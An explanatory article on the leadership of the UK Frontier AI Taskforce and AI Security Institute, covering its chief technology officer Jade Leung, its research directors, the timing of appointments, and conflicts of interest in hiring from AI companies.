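The organisation's chief technology officer runs the technical team and its testing. Billy Perrigo wrote in TIME in 2024 that Leung's main tasks were hiring staff and overseeing tests of whether a model could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. A research director leads one line of science. According to the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Research Director* (2025), the successful candidate would direct one of three teams or propose a new one. One team worked on safeguards, the defences that stop people from misusing a model. Another worked on cyberattacks and autonomous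 systems, and the third on "control", which means limiting the damage an AI system can do if it does not behave as intended.

If a company gives the Institute a new model three weeks before release, the chief technology officer decides which risks to test, who will do the work and whether the results are reliable enough to send to the director. The research director for cyberattacks works out how to measure a model's hacking skill, and will probably still be working on that after the model comes out.

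Nate Burnikell, a career official, also led the technical research and evaluation teams as a deputy director, so Leung was not their only manager. Perhaps Burnikell handled plans, budgets and staffing while Leung made the technical decisions, but that is a guess.

### The research directors

Yarin Gal, the Taskforce's first research director, ran a machine learning group at Oxford. He kept his post there as associate professor, so he presumably worked for the Taskforce part-time. David Krueger of Cambridge had a looser, consultative role. He helped plan the research programme before the Bletchley summit, and Hogarth did not give him a title in the progress reports.

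Rumman Chowdhury joined in October 2023 to work on safety infrastructure and on AI's effects on society. She ran Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, and had led an ethics team at Twitter. That summer she had also led a large public event where visitors tried to make AI models misbehave.

Krueger and Chowdhury had both left their roles by 5 February 2024, when Hogarth published the UK government's third progress report. Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy. Chowdhury and the Institute had agreed to work together in other ways, partly so that she could continue her other projects. Hogarth also announced in the report two new research directors, Chris Summerfield and Geoffrey Irving. Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience who had begun collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up, would lead the work on societal impacts, one of the subjects Chowdhury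 had joined to develop.

Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He is best known for "debate", a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, so that people can supervise systems that know more than they do. In *Reflections on AISI* he wrote that he joined in December 2023 but officially started in April 2024. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Later, as chief scientist, he spent about 80% of it advising most of the research teams.

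| Person | Came from | Role | Arrival | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | Research director | Announced September 2023 | Unclear; still listed in May 2024 |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | Helped to plan the research | By September 2023 | By February 2024 |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence | Safety infrastructure and societal impacts | October 2023 | By February 2024 |
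| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer from 2024 | October 2023 | Left the full-time post in September 2026 |
| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford | Research director | Announced February 2024 | Still listed under Beaumont (2025–26) |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Research director, then chief scientist | April 2024 | Announced in 2026 that he was leaving |

Irving and Summerfield therefore worked for the Institute, not the Taskforce. In 2023 the Taskforce relied on outside organisations for much of its expertise. Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits, who had led a safety evaluation at OpenAI, ran the cybersecurity work. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment to develop tests of AI's social effects. By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations.

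### Leung's route into government

Leung's background was more in governance than engineering. Her Oxford doctorate was on governing AI, and Hogarth recommended the thesis to any reader with "interest and energy to spare". She helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then based at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and was its head of research and partnerships, according to GovAI's page *Jade Leung*.

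Leung worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, first as an adviser on governance and policy. BusinessCloud reports that she was promoted to governance lead in June 2022. Her work there covered the regulation of the most capable models, international governance and safety protocols for future models. She also co-wrote *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a paper on testing for the kinds of danger the Taskforce later studied.

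Choosing Jade Leung as chief technology officer makes more sense at the Institute than it would at a company, which would probably look for an engineer. The Institute's tests exist to inform government decisions, and Gal and Irving could supply the machine learning expertise.

### When she became chief technology officer

Leung joined the Taskforce in October 2023 and became chief technology officer between early February and late May 2024. Hogarth welcomed her in the Taskforce's second progress report, on 30 October 2023, but gave her no title. In February he called her a "safety protocols pioneer", again without a title, and named Gal, Irving and Summerfield as the three research directors. In the AI Safety Institute's fourth progress report, published just before the Seoul summit in May, he wrote that she had joined "in October last year" and listed her appointment as chief technology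 officer among the Institute's actions since February.

Journalists have given an earlier date. Perrigo wrote that Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 to become chief technology officer, and BusinessCloud also gave that month for the title. Markson gave only the year, 2023. All three wrote after the appointment and probably gave the date she arrived as the date she took the title. Hogarth's reports are better evidence because he wrote them at the time, as the organisation's chair.

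Hogarth gave Leung no title in October, but that alone is weak evidence that she did not yet hold the post. He gave Chowdhury no title then either, yet wrote in February that he had announced her as a research director. Leung may also have done much of the job before she had the title. But Hogarth announced the post as new in May, which would be hard to explain if she had held it since October.

The Taskforce almost certainly never had a chief technology officer, because it became the Institute at the start of November 2023, at least three months before Leung was appointed to that post. The Taskforce's main technical product was a set of ten-minute demonstrations at Bletchley on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Leung joined at most a few weeks before the demonstrations, so Gal, Krueger, Burnikell and the outside partners had probably done most of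 the planning.

### Counting years of experience

By Hogarth's count, the team's combined experience in frontier AI grew from 3 years in June 2023 to 50 in early September, 150 at the end of October and 168 in January 2024. He wrote in his October report that the Taskforce had promised in September to hold itself accountable by this number, and in February he called it the "core KPI" (key performance indicator).

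Much of the total is probably experience in machine learning research in general, rather than in frontier AI. The Institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024, so the average would be about seven years each, unless the count included many other people. Seven years earlier, nobody had yet published the design on which ChatGPT is based.

Hogarth did not explain how he counted part-time academics such as Gal, or people who had accepted a job but not started. Irving, who had eight years in machine learning, had already agreed to join by January. If Hogarth included him, his eight years account for nearly half of the increase from 150 to 168, even though he would not start for another three months.

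In a sum of years of experience, one veteran also counts the same as five recent graduates with a few years each, and the total does not show whether the team had the biologists or security specialists it needed. By this measure, growth slowed sharply after the summit, from 100 extra years in under eight weeks to 18 in about three months. In May 2024 Hogarth instead gave a headcount of more than 30 technical researchers, which is cruder but much easier to check.

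### The case for hiring from AI companies

Leung and Irving came from companies whose models the Institute would test. Hogarth's reports and later statements by Leung and Irving together contain a fairly complete argument for hiring people from such companies.

The argument is that more capable models could make serious attacks easier, so somebody has to test them, and the companies should not be the only testers. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth called for "a neutral third party", because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework". Irving supported this from experience in *Why I joined AISI*. He wrote that most people at the companies mean well, but the market constantly pushes them to put speed ahead of caution.

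The argument also assumes that good testing takes people who have worked on these models, and that many of them work for the companies. This is its weakest step, because the government could fill many posts without hiring from the companies. By September 2023 Hogarth had recruited from non-profits and an academic research centre as well as from DeepMind and Microsoft, and two of the three research directors in February 2024 were Oxford academics. But outsiders usually lack first-hand knowledge of how a company trains a model and decides that it is ready for release.

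Finally, such people must be willing to work for less money. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote in October 2023. Leung took a large pay cut, and told Perrigo it was worth it because decisions about governing AI belong with a body that represents the public. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, listed recruiting technical talent on lower salaries among the Institute's successes. Pay has also helped recruitment somewhat, though. In 2025 senior technical staff generally earned between £105,000 and £145,000, and the Institute would consider more for a research director.

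A tester who has just left OpenAI may not be neutral. They may still own a stake in the company, hope to return to it, or have absorbed its view of which risks matter.

The government published its reply in one sentence of the September 2023 report, which bound all appointees to DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy and the standard business appointment rules. Under a conflict-of-interest policy, staff declare their interests and the department decides how to handle them. For example, if a researcher who owned OpenAI shares joined a test of an OpenAI model, the department could ask them to sell the shares or move them to other work.

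Under the business appointment rules, officials may need permission to take a new job after leaving government, and the government can make them wait or restrict their lobbying. The process is most visible for former ministers. When Sunak planned to become a senior adviser to Anthropic, a committee examined his past decisions on AI and published the risks in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. Departments handle most officials' cases themselves, with much less publicity.

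These rules address the worry about money reasonably well, provided that DSIT enforced them. The department published Hogarth's outside interests, but the September report contained no commitment to do the same for researchers, so outsiders had to trust that DSIT was enforcing the rules.

The rules do little about shared assumptions, and Irving has admitted to some of his own. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. In *Reflections on AISI* he called this "a bad take" and blamed it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He also thought groupthink had narrowed the companies' safety research. He was already a research director at the Institute when he started to see this differently, so the objection has some force. But his change of mind suggests that people can let go of such assumptions. Hiring academics alongside people from the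 companies is probably a better remedy than any declaration of shares.

So far there is little sign of technical leaders going back to the companies. Krueger returned to academia, and Irving planned to start a non-profit for alignment research. Leung took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, a policy research centre, alongside her new government roles.

The Institute's reliance on companies for access to models limits its independence more seriously than anyone's employment history does. It has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out, so even testers with no ties to the industry would need the companies' cooperation. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the Institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and access did not resume for 17 days.

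### Two jobs and two reporting lines

In August 2025 Leung became the Prime Minister's AI adviser and stayed on as chief technology officer, as Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) reported. She split her time between Downing Street and the Institute. She reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State as adviser, and presumably to the Institute's director as chief technology officer. The director answered to Ilott, by then a director general. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director that September, was therefore probably managing someone with direct access to the Prime Minister.

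The appointment let the Prime Minister hear about the Institute's findings from someone who understood them, and it helped with hiring. Twelve days later, the Institute advertised for a research director, offering the chance to work with its "CTO/Prime Minister's Advisor".

Suppose that in the spring of 2026 early tests suggest that a new model can break into well-defended networks. Beaumont, Leung's manager at the Institute, decides to spend two more weeks checking the result. That afternoon the Prime Minister asks Leung whether there is anything he should know. She would be failing him as an adviser if she kept quiet. She can probably satisfy both by telling the Prime Minister about the result, making clear that it is provisional, and letting Beaumont know that she has done so. Officials often give ministers advice based on incomplete evidence.

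Holding both jobs is harder when their aims differ. As adviser, Leung was supposed to help Britain benefit from AI, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government makes it easier to build data centres. As chief technology officer, she oversaw tests of AI companies' products. If a company was considering a large investment in Britain and its model did badly in a test, Leung could be advising the Prime Minister on how to attract the company while being responsible for the test result. Being open about the conflict would not be enough. She would need to hand that company's tests to someone else, such as Irving. The UK government's short announcement of her appointment did not mention any such arrangement.

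There is no public sign that such a conflict affected a test. While she held both posts, the Institute reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a long attack on a corporate network, a finding that reflected poorly on the safety of both companies' models. In May 2026 Leung told The Star that the speed of the technology compared with governments kept her up at night. Holding both posts more clearly limited her time for the Institute, which had about 100 technical staff. As Transformer noted, it was no longer her only focus.

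### The post after Leung

On 23 September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would leave both full-time posts at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She would become Vice-Chair of the Institute and Security Adviser to the AI Taskforce of 2026, which Ilott manages. The Cabinet Office described the new work as strategic advice and did not mention managing staff. She would still work for both a body that promotes AI use and one that tests AI's dangers, but she would probably not directly control the tests.

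The Cabinet Office also credited her with "a leading role in establishing" the Institute. That is fair if it refers to the research team, but she had little time to influence the decision to create the Institute, which Sunak announced the month she joined the Taskforce.

The AI Security Institute does not appear to have named a new chief technology officer by early December 2026. The September announcement included a promise of a new AI adviser for the Prime Minister but did not mention the chief technology officer vacancy. In October, none of the eight openings on the Institute's recruitment page was for that post, though one was a call for potential research directors.

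The AI Security Institute may not intend to fill the post. In June it sought a Chief Research Officer who would "own the institute's technical vision" and decide which technical subjects to concentrate on. That role would cover much of Leung's job and some of Irving's, and it also appears to be vacant. Irving, who planned to stay on as an adviser, invited experienced researchers to "come and do my job" in his farewell essay.
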